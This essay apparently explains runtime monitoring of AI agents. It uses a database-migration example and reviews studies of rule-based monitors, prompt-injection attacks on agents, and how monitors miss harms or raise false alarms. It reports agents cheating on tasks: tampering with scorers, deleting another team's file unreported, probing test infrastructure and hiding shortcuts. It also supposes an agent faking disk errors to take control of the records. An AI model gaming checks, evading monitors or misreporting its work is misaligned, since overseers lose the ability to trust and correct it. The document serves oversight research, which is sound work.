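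| Type of check | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the item has a new version number | 0% | 80% |
| Test the safety condition again as part of the action | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% reflects the mix of cases that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

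The rule about deleting server A resembles the version check, since even a write that changes only a timestamp requires another $5 comparison. Testing the condition itself is more precise, but it covers only the dangers someone wrote into the condition. In five further tests, the danger was outside the condition. For example, another job had started using a file the agent was about to delete. The condition check let through all five unsafe actions. The version check stopped three and missed the two in which the change was in a different table.

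The source of the version number also matters. In one variant, the check used the number the language model wrote in its request. Some models often wrote a different number from the one in their input, and that number sometimes happened to match the new version. In a replay of 3,456 requests from three small models, 4.9% ended in an unsafe action. When the software around the agent supplied the number it had recorded, none did.

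Some gaps in a trace are deliberate, because recording every event slows a program down. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) describes monitoring that switches off at times to limit the slowdown. If the trace contains a comparison, a gap and then a request to delete A, the gap may hide a write. The monitor can then only estimate the probability that the rule holds. Before a step that nobody can undo, it is safer to assume that every gap hides a write and compare the servers again.

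### Labelling free text

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) divide the work as MENTOR does. A language model labels the free text, and an ordinary program checks the temporal-logic formulas against the labels. They proved that the program's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always right, provided the labels are perfect.

As labellers, six models were 77–79% accurate in a truck-delivery task, 87–99% in a cooking game and 98–99% in a simulated science laboratory. In the delivery task, the largest models did no better than the small ones. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

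High accuracy on single labels can still leave errors in most runs. If each label is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, all 50 labels in a run are right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Many errors don't affect any rule, but one false "match" just before the deletion could cause the company to lose its data.

A wrong label can also make a formula permanently false. Alamdari and colleagues restart the formula after each violation so that one mistake doesn't end the monitoring. Despite these errors, small labelling models combined with the program matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log. The larger models became less accurate when related events were further apart or when there were more rules to check.

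### Five general rules tested on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work on existing recordings from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, and some of the material they read contains planted malicious instructions. STAC has 483 attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. The researchers replayed the recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with time limits, without running any agent.

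Each of the five rules requires an approval before a certain type of action:

| Rule | Actions that need an earlier approval |
|---|---|
| Destruction | Deleting, cancelling, purging |
| Protection | Disabling a safeguard, unlocking |
| Money | Paying, transferring |
| Sharing | Sending, sharing, uploading |
| Devices and settings | Adjusting a device, changing a configuration |

As a formula, the first rule is

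G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)).

A program assigned each tool to a type, or counted it as an approval, by looking for certain words in its name.

The main AgentDojo test used runs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without any defence. Of 6,680 attacks, 1,931 succeeded, and at least one rule fired on 1,354 of these, or 70.1%. The rules also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). Across 22 models, the rules caught 48% to 92% of successful attacks and fired on 17% to 35% of harmless runs.

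On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitoring programs flagged the same number, which suggests that MonPoly applied the rules correctly but not that they are good rules. STAC contains only attacks, so it gives no benign firing rate. (On a third benchmark, R-Judge, where the harm often lies in what a message says, detection was much lower.)

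In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, no rule fired until that call, which would still be early enough for a monitor that can refuse calls to stop it. But the study cannot show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

### Why the rules only detected types of action

The rules were meant to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user gives the task in a single message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a particular step. Since *approved(a)* is never true, the first rule fires on every deletion, giving the same verdicts as a list of risky words would.

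The results therefore depend on how often honest work involves the same actions as an attack:

| Type of work | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, nearly every attack moves money, but so do most ordinary tasks.

STAC contains a few apparent approvals. In one chain, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The rule counts the first call as an approval, so it doesn't fire, although the chain is an attack. The call's name shows that the agent used a confirmation tool, but not that a person agreed to the deletion.

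Names also caused a mistake in the study. The list of approval words at first included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Calls that invited users to Slack or removed them from it therefore counted as approvals and kept the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Correcting this raised detection on messaging tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The researchers labelled 54 tools by hand, and the corrected program gave 47 of them the same label. Using the hand-made labels in the replay raised AgentDojo detection to 79.9%, but it also raised the firing rate on benign tasks to 43.9%. More accurate labels cannot make the rules more selective if benign tasks and attacks use the same categories of action.

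### Tying a payment to a known payee

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier that appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account that appears only in an email. Both runs end with a payment call, so the monitor needs each run's history to distinguish them.

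A narrower rule fires only if the payee is new:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

A similar rule for office work fires only if the agent emails someone who has not appeared as a contact. The table compares each narrower rule with the general rule it replaces.

| Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
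| Any sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The narrower payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms but missed about one in eight of the attacks that the general rule detected. The GPT-4o figures rest on only 25 harmless banking runs. In 700 such runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. The overall gain was smaller because the other general rules still fired. With both narrower rules in the set of five, the false-alarm rate across all four types of work fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection hardly changed.

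The payee rule also needs a trustworthy source for which payees are known. If the monitor accepts text that an outsider can write, the outsider can influence the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues address this by trusting a value only when it comes in the answer to a lookup that the agent made. A payee in the bank's reply to a request for past transactions would count as known, but a payee in an incoming message would not.

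This change stopped every evasion tested without affecting detection or how often the rule fired on benign runs. The weak and strong versions of the rule therefore look equally good on ordinary recordings, and only a test with an attacker reveals the difference. The change doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

Some systems deliberately withhold tool results from the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results, because those could contain planted instructions. So if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

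### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues counted how many recordings contain the facts that rules about history need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Real timestamps | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None |
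| Whether the action is reversible | None | None |

These recordings have no timestamps, so no one can use them to test a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours". The researchers had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can apply such a rule.

They propose that every event in a trace have 12 fields. For the deletion of server A, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
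|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3 March, 16:20 |
| Actor | Migration agent |
| Tool | Server manager |
| Action | Delete |
| Object | Server A |
| Recipient | None |
| Source | Server name taken from the approved plan |
| Approval ID | Approval 118, for deleting A |
| Session ID | Database move 7 |
| State before | A online; copy on B verified |
| State after | A gone; copy on B verified |
| Trust domain | The company's internal systems |

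With this entry, a monitor could check that approval 118 covers this server and is recent enough. It could also detect that a different session had used the approval.

An approval field achieves little if nobody can give approval during the run. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask before changing anything. The user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of those runs, but before the harmful step in only 0.6% of STAC chains. Approvals can therefore be recorded, but only if the agent stops and asks.

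### How many alarms are real

A detection rate of 70.1% doesn't mean that 70.1% of alarms are real. That share also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of runs contain a successful attack and the rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a successful attack | 100 | 70 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 2,901 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,971 |

Only 70 of the 2,971 alarms are real, or about 2.4%. In general, if attacks have frequency *p*, the detection rate is *d* and the benign firing rate is *f*, the share of real alarms is

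pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The benign firing rate matters most here because nearly all runs are harmless. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 3.3%. Cutting the benign firing rate to 1% without changing detection would raise that share to 41%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using their general rules to choose runs for a person to review, not to block calls.

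*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer break-ins, using the example of a log with a million entries a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% are real, and Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

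A later experiment with coding agents supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

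The company was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful had they been working on their own projects. If reviewers did equally badly with the 2,971 alarms, they would stop only about ten of the 70 attacks.

### False alarms over a long run

Long runs give a monitor many chances to be wrong. With 20 conditions and 50 steps, it makes 1,000 checks. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that a harmless run raises at least one is

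1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

About 99% of harmless runs would therefore raise at least one false alarm, with an average of five per run. To reduce that share to 5%, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 20,000 times.

Real errors are rarely independent. A rule that miscategorizes one harmless tool fires in every run that uses the tool and perhaps in no others, so the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Some checks make no random errors; comparing a correct total with $200, for example, always gives the right answer. The calculation therefore applies mainly to conditions that depend on labels, estimates or unreliable measurements.

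Anthropic's check for Claude Code uses a second stage that reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000. The slower second stage, which rechecks only the calls that the first stage flags, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

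Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. Claude Code therefore lets the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and can try something safer, and the run stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm thus usually leads to one retry. A tripwire that halts the run needs a condition with a much lower false-alarm rate, because a single false alarm stops the work.

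### When a check is worth its cost

Applying a rule to a trace takes very little computing time. In the replay study, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second. Obtaining the facts can be expensive, however. Comparing the two servers, for example, cost $5. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) takes the expense of each check into account and treats a check as worth making only if the answer could lead to a better decision.

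Suppose a later step has a precondition that an outside event may destroy. If the agent learns of the failure in time, it can switch to the best alternative plan, with value v(alternative). If it doesn't, it attempts the step and has to recover, which leaves a result of lower value, v(failure). The expected value of a perfectly reliable check is

Pr(failure) × (v(alternative) − v(failure)).

The check is worthwhile if this is more than it costs.

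One of Boutilier's test problems has three steps, and completing the plan is worth 20. Consider the precondition of step 3, which costs 0.7 to check. Attempting step 3 after it has failed leaves a result worth 2. The alternatives get worse as the plan proceeds, because the agent has committed itself further:

| Time of the check | Value of the alternative | Gain from learning of a failure | Check pays if the chance of failure is above |
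|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 12 | 10 | 7% |
| Before step 2 | 8 | 6 | 12% |
| Before step 3 | 4 | 2 | 35% |

If the precondition is true at the start and has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it has about a 2% chance of failing before step 3, so none of these checks is worthwhile. If there is already a 10% chance that it has failed at the start, checking before step 1 is worthwhile, but waiting until later to check is not. An early check misses failures that happen afterwards, and it may react to a problem that would have gone away, such as a traffic jam on a road that the driver will reach in several hours.

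Unreliable checks are worth less. Suppose a check before step 3 detects 90% of failures but also reports a failure in 10% of the cases where nothing is wrong. If the chance of failure was 2% beforehand, a reported failure raises it only to about 16%. Continuing is then still worth about 17 on average, compared with 4 for the alternative. The agent should therefore continue whatever the check reports, so the check is worth nothing.

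Finding the best schedule of checks for a whole plan is much harder, because each check affects the value of the others. An exact solution for the three-step problem took 2.7 hours on a 550 MHz computer. Boutilier's approximation, which first solves the problem for each precondition separately, took six seconds. The value of its decisions was on average within 5% of the best possible.

In the database move, suppose there is a 1% chance that the copy on B is damaged. Comparing the servers halfway through the copy costs $5 and could save at most the remaining $35 of copying, so it is worth at most 0.01 × $35, or 35 cents. Suppose the company instead makes the same $5 comparison just before deleting A. If it finds damage, the company pays $75 to copy and compare again. If nobody checks, rebuilding the lost records would cost $20,000. The comparison is then worth 0.01 × ($20,000 − $75), or about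 $199.

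## Why every condition can hold while the purpose fails

A $5 comparison that can save $20,000 of rebuilding is good value if it compares what matters to the customers. Suppose the comparison tool only counts records. It finds 1,000,000 on each server, the monitor marks the comparison as passed, and the agent directs customers to B, where every address is blank. The trace is accurate and none of the six conditions has failed. But the plan was meant to keep every customer's record available at lower cost, and the records customers now reach are missing their addresses.

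### Two aims, one trace

A similar problem arises with the agent's aim, meaning what its behaviour is in fact directed at. Three agents with different aims might carry out the database plan:

- The first aims to get every customer's record safely onto B.
- The second aims to have the monitor report that every condition holds.
- The third aims to control the only live copy of the records, and will change the passwords on B once A is gone.

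All three have a reason to back up A, copy the records, compare the servers and redirect the traffic. If nothing unexpected happens, they make the same calls and receive the same results until A is gone.

A monitor that reads only the trace is a function M, which assigns a verdict to each trace τ. If an agent with aim *x* and an agent with aim *y* have both produced τ, the verdict is M(τ) in both cases. A monitor that approves the first agent at that point therefore approves the third one too. Adding conditions or using a cleverer program makes no difference, because the argument applies to every function of τ. (Hyperproperties are out of a monitor's reach for a related reason, since the information they need is in other runs.)

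Language models choose partly at random, so a more realistic version of the argument uses probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of aim *y* against aim *x* after the trace are

P(y | τ) / P(x | τ) = [P(τ | y) / P(τ | x)] × [P(y) / P(x)].

If both aims make the trace equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose the company believes that one agent in 100 has the third aim and the rest have the first. After four faultless steps, its estimate is still one in 100. Only behaviour that is more likely under one aim than the other can change the estimate. If agents with the third aim tried an outside password in half of their runs, and the others never did, a run without such an attempt would lower the estimate to about one in 200. But an agent that knows about the tripwire has a reason to avoid outside passwords whatever its aim, and then a run without an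 attempt is no evidence of which aim it has.

A monitor can therefore report that the conditions have held so far, but it cannot show what the agent is aiming at. Some agents do have aims that differ from their users'. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and tried to hide something. These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many incidents went unnoticed.

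### What a monitor can do without knowing the aim

The monitor can still prevent the harms on its list. It blocks any of the three agents from deleting A without a valid comparison, because its decision depends on the call and the stored values. If the company adds a ban on changing passwords on B, and the monitor sees every call that could change one, the third agent can't lock the company out, even if nobody has detected that it intends to.

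In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang reports a test of this kind by a company that sells security for agents. The researchers told five leading models to cheat, so their intent to cheat was certain. A single fixed policy on tool calls reduced the number of successful cheats by about 79%, though about a fifth of the cheats still succeeded. The reduction came without any change in what the agents were trying to do.

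However, preventing the listed harms doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues count a task as a safe success only if the agent completes it correctly and the trace satisfies the safety property. They describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings were safe successes because the agents found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study, and Soteria and MENTOR did much better by guiding the agent as well as blocking unsafe actions.

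The agent's aim also does not determine whether the plan achieves its purpose. The first agent, which has the same aim as the approver, may deliver blank addresses because of a faulty copying tool. The second agent aims only to satisfy the monitor, but it will achieve the purpose in any run where meeting the conditions happens to require it.

### Adding a condition after each failure

The obvious response to the blank addresses is a better comparison, so the company requires a checksum, a fingerprint of all the records, to be the same on A and B. In the next trial the checksums match, but B refuses every customer because the copying tool copied only the records, and server A kept the list of who may read each record in a separate file.

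The company can add a condition about permissions too, and carry on in this way:

| Condition added | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record counts on A and B are equal | 800 records are missing | Addresses on B are blank |
| Checksums of the records are equal | Addresses on B are blank | Access permissions are lost |
| Permissions on A and B are equal | Customers cannot log in | B has no search index, so requests time out |
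| 1,000 test customers each get their record within two seconds | Requests time out | The rent on B triples after a month |

A condition C is necessary for a purpose P if P cannot succeed without it (P → C), and sufficient if it guarantees that P succeeds (C → P). Each condition in the table is necessary, or close to it, and rules out runs that the earlier ones would have let through, but even together they do not guarantee that the purpose succeeds.

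In terms of sets, let S be all the runs that serve the purpose and Aₙ all the runs that satisfy the first *n* conditions. If every condition is necessary, then

S ⊆ Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁.

Each repair shrinks the permitted set towards S, but the list of conditions is sufficient only if Aₙ = S. The monitor cannot detect when this is true, because it reports that all *n* conditions hold for every run in Aₙ, whether or not the run is also in S.

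For some purposes, a list of conditions can be practically sufficient. If the company wanted only for B to hold the same million records as A at noon, a good checksum would be practically enough to confirm it. "Every customer can still reach their record" is a much broader requirement that depends on networks, passwords, customers' software and what happens next month. Many of those facts never appear in the trace.

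A repair can also make a condition too strict. If B stores dates in a different format, the checksums differ even though every customer's record is intact. The purpose can then be met without equal checksums, so a monitor that requires them will reject some good runs while still permitting some bad ones.

Conditions derived by regression can still miss the purpose, because somebody has to state the right goal first. The stated goal for the database was that the copy is verified, traffic goes to B, and A is gone. If "verified" means equal checksums, all three statements are true in the run that lost the permissions.

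### The frame problem

The difficulty of listing everything that should stay the same resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. They pointed out that a logical description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays as it was. If a robot paints a box, the statement "the box is now red" does not rule out that the box has also moved. A programmer could add a sentence for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but with five actions and 1,000 facts this could take nearly 5,000 sentences.

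Shakey's planner, STRIPS, avoided having to state everything an action leaves unchanged by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists. But the description of the copying step in the database plan doesn't mention permissions, so a planner using this convention would not predict that they will be missing afterward.

The approver faces a similar problem, but with the company's wishes rather than with facts. The company wants the move to preserve the permissions, and also the response times, the nightly backups and its legal right to keep the data in the country where B is located. Nobody wrote these down because they seemed obvious.

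One option is to forbid every change except those on a list. The monitor could require B to be byte-for-byte identical to A except for its name and network address. This would have detected both the blank addresses and the lost permissions without anyone having to anticipate either.

But a new server needs different security keys, different hardware settings and probably a newer operating system. The company must list each of these as an exception, and a harmful change can fall within an exception. For example, a newer operating system might drop support for the login method that some customers use. The rule also covers only what the monitor can read. If an old phone app has A's network address built in, its users will lose access when the agent deletes A, even though every byte on B is correct.

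### When breaking the plan serves its purpose

Conditions can also fail in a run that gives the approver exactly what they wanted. Suppose the agent has spent $95 and confirmed that A and B match, and then B's disk starts producing errors. The agent finds a third server, C, at the same rent as B. It copies the records to C for $70, compares A with C for $5, directs customers to C for $2 and deletes A. This brings the total to $172, and every customer can reach their record at lower cost.

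This run breaks the plan. Traffic never reaches B, so the six-hour condition fails, and a monitor that permits only the planned steps would block the copy to C.

The conditions also protect the wrong things after the change. The monitor would let the agent delete A without comparing it with C, because A and B passed their comparison and nobody has written to either since. The approver wrote the deletion rule to ensure that a good live copy exists before A is deleted, but the rule mentions only B.

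Following the plan and serving its purpose are therefore separate questions, with four possible combinations:

| | The purpose succeeds | The purpose fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent follows the plan** | The records reach B intact and customers use them there | The records reach B without their permissions, and nobody can log in |
| **The agent departs from the plan** | B's disk is failing, so the agent moves the records to C | The agent deletes A before any comparison |

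A monitor with conditions taken from the plan checks whether those conditions hold, but the approver cares whether the plan achieves its purpose. The monitor works well to the extent that, in most runs, the purpose is achieved when the conditions all hold and fails when one is broken. It misses a failure when every condition holds but the purpose fails, and it raises a false alarm when a condition is broken but the purpose is still achieved.

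Letting the agent depart from the plan whenever it gives a good reason would be a mistake, because the third agent, whose goal is to control the records, could also report disk errors and then move everything to its own server. If the agent's report is the only evidence of the errors, the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. A disk reading from other software would help, as would asking the approver, who can decide about C while A is still running and nothing is urgent.

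### Five kinds of content that conditions miss

A condition can check for blank addresses and lost permissions once somebody has thought of them, because both are facts about a server. Other parts of a purpose are harder to express as a condition.

Every condition can hold while the text an agent writes defeats the plan's purpose. Suppose the plan tells the agent to email every customer before a move. A monitor can check that a million messages went to the right addresses on time. Those checks don't establish whether the message explains the move or warns customers that they will lose their records unless they reply within an hour.

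The conditions also don't capture the agent's reasons. The agent may have corrected the 12 misspelt addresses because they were wrong, or because it was testing whether small edits to customer data would go unchallenged. The calls are the same in both cases, but an approver who knew the reason would expect very different behaviour in the next steps. Kekatos and colleagues state that their monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's reasoning. The agent may explain its reasons in writing, but that explanation is again free text, and it may be false.

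When the agent fails to do something, there is no call for a monitor to check. While copying, the agent might find a note saying that a hospital's program reads from A every night and tell no one. A condition can require a report at the end of the run with certain numbers in it, but it can't list everything a conscientious employee would have thought worth reporting.

Conditions also capture little about priorities among goals. Suppose the agent has spent $196 when it finds a reason to doubt the backup. A new backup costs $20, which would exceed the $200 spending limit, so the agent can't make one, though the approver would gladly pay an extra $16 before an irreversible deletion. Because a run either meets the limit or breaks it, a $16 overspend counts the same as a $16,000 one. The company could write a rule for this trade-off, but it would then need one for every other pair of goals that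 might conflict.

Finally, the conditions leave out what the approver would say about a case nobody foresaw. An hour into the move, a court orders the company to preserve server A as evidence. The approver would cancel the deletion immediately, but no condition mentions courts. The approver had not considered the question before the order arrived, so there was no answer to write down.

### Structural rules and harmful text

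Kekatos and colleagues measured how much these gaps matter for their five general rules, which had flagged about seven in ten attacks on AgentDojo and STAC. They also applied the rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| R-Judge records | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 301 | 71 | 23.6% |
| Safe | 270 | 44 | 16.3% |

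The verdicts are very weak evidence of whether a record is safe. Overall, 53% of the records are unsafe. The share is 62% among the 115 that the rules flagged and 50% among the 456 that they did not, so a record that raises no alarm is about as likely to be unsafe as safe.

Kekatos and colleagues' explanation is that most unsafe R-Judge records are unsafe because their text leaks private information, spreads false claims or gives dangerous advice, while the sequence of calls looks ordinary. The researchers expect other rule-based checkers to do no better.

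In STAC, about 29% of cases involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's answer. The rules detected 72.8% of the other cases, which, given the overall rate, implies that they detected roughly 70% of this group. They flagged these cases only because the agent used a suspicious type of tool to deliver the text, and would have flagged a harmless message sent with the same tool, so the 70% doesn't show that the rules can recognize harmful meaning.

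The rules missed 136 STAC chains for a more ordinary reason. These chains end in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as editing a spam filter, changing a calendar or adding text to a file. Somebody could write more rules to cover these actions.

In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without asking the owner. None of the general rules flagged it. Kekatos and colleagues then added a rule that permanent access requires prior consent, and the monitor flagged the record. A simple condition was enough to catch a failure that seems to require an understanding of households, but it was written only after someone had read the record.

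Rules for a particular plan should do better on structure than these five general ones, but they would have the same trouble with the content of a message.

### How often agents satisfy a check and defeat its intent

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines "reward hacking" as behaviour that satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Such behaviour is hard both to measure and to monitor because, if a program could reliably recognise it, the task's designers would have made that program one of the checks. Measurements usually depend on people or language models reading the runs, and both make mistakes. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and has a program detect when an agent takes one. This works reliably for the planted shortcuts because the designers know in advance what to look for.

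The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company has tested 20 models.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion freed up space, as the task required, but the other team lost its work file.

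| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rank relative to GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon is unclear. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be sampling error. How much a company needs to worry about an agent satisfying the conditions without serving the purpose therefore depends heavily on which model it uses.

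The tracker measures agents, so we can't tell from its scores how many of these runs a monitor would have stopped. A condition can forbid tampering with a scorer or crossing a boundary. A rule against deleting files that another team has open would have saved the file in the build cache, if the person who set the task had thought of it. The hard case is an agent that reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, and the overall score does not separate this case from the others. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking the mix of cases.

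Agents may also change their behaviour based on what they learn about the checks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

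Examples had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents working on the same plan can read each other's submissions, it may be wise to remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

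### Do narrow tasks close the gap?

A defender of runtime conditions can reply that this problem arises with vague purposes, and that an agent given a narrow task with an exact result will have few ways to meet every condition and still fail the purpose.

Good evidence supports this reply. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that translates each proposed action into mathematical constraints and uses a solver to check them against fixed security rules. They assumed the language model was an adversary that knew every rule and might split a forbidden action into innocent-looking parts. In a multi-step bank transfer task, no attack succeeded and the monitor blocked no legitimate transfers. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a second test, an agent tried for 12 rounds to move data out of a simulated company, then gave up.

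This guarantee assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the model cannot change the rules. It also depends on Wu and colleagues' definition of an unsafe state as one that violates the rules, so zero successful attacks means zero rule violations. If the account owner wants to prevent exactly what the rules forbid, such as more than a set amount leaving the account, the guarantee covers everything the owner wants.

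Computer security tests also check a narrow condition, whether the agent has found a "flag", a hidden string of characters. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the British government's AI evaluators gave each task clear rules and a defined path to the solution, but all five models they tested still tried to get around the rules. The institute counted any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models also failed to report what they had done.

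These tasks require an exact string, but evaluators use them to learn whether the model can break into a system. A model that finds the string on the web can give the right answer without showing that ability. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem in programming tests, where an agent can pass an exact test by looking up how people later fixed the bug.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how much a more precise specification helps. It ran 22 models on 23 security tasks with three versions of the instructions, and the researchers checked each of the 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

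That large improvement partly supports the reply. But eight models still passed by cheating, four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions than without them, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. The instructions were only text that a model could ignore. A monitor could block the listed behaviours, but it would have no rule against whatever method a model tried next. Security tests may exaggerate the problem for ordinary work, since they put a valuable answer within reach and focus attention on getting past barriers.

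A precise condition must also be translated accurately into formal language. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept their meaning.

One way to test whether a task is narrow enough is to ask whether the approver would accept every run that satisfies the conditions, however the agent did it. "Pay invoice 311, $400, to the supplier's account on file, by Friday" fails this test, even though it is specific. A monitor can check the amount, the account and the date, but an agent could satisfy all three conditions by paying for goods that never arrived, which the company would not want.

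The conditions in the database plan differ on this test. The company wants the billing table left alone, whatever the agent's reasons for touching it, so that condition matches what the company wants. The same is nearly true of the $200 limit. Equal record counts fail the test badly, because the company doesn't want a million records for their own sake.

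## Judging whether the steps still serve the goal

The company moving its database could keep adding conditions and still not know whether the run is heading toward the result it wants. Some methods look for more direct evidence. One estimates how far the run is from its goal, another uses a language model to compare the steps with the goal, and a third examines the reasoning the agent writes while it works.

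### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives the example of a box that trucks and planes must carry to an airport in another city. On any route, the box must at some point be at the first city's airport with the plane, and later inside the plane at the second airport. A landmark can also be a set of alternatives, such as "the truck is at one of these three places".

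In the database example, the goal was to have the copy verified, traffic going to B, and A gone. Given the descriptions of the five actions, every plan that reaches this goal must also produce a backup and a copy on B, so the existence of each is also a landmark.

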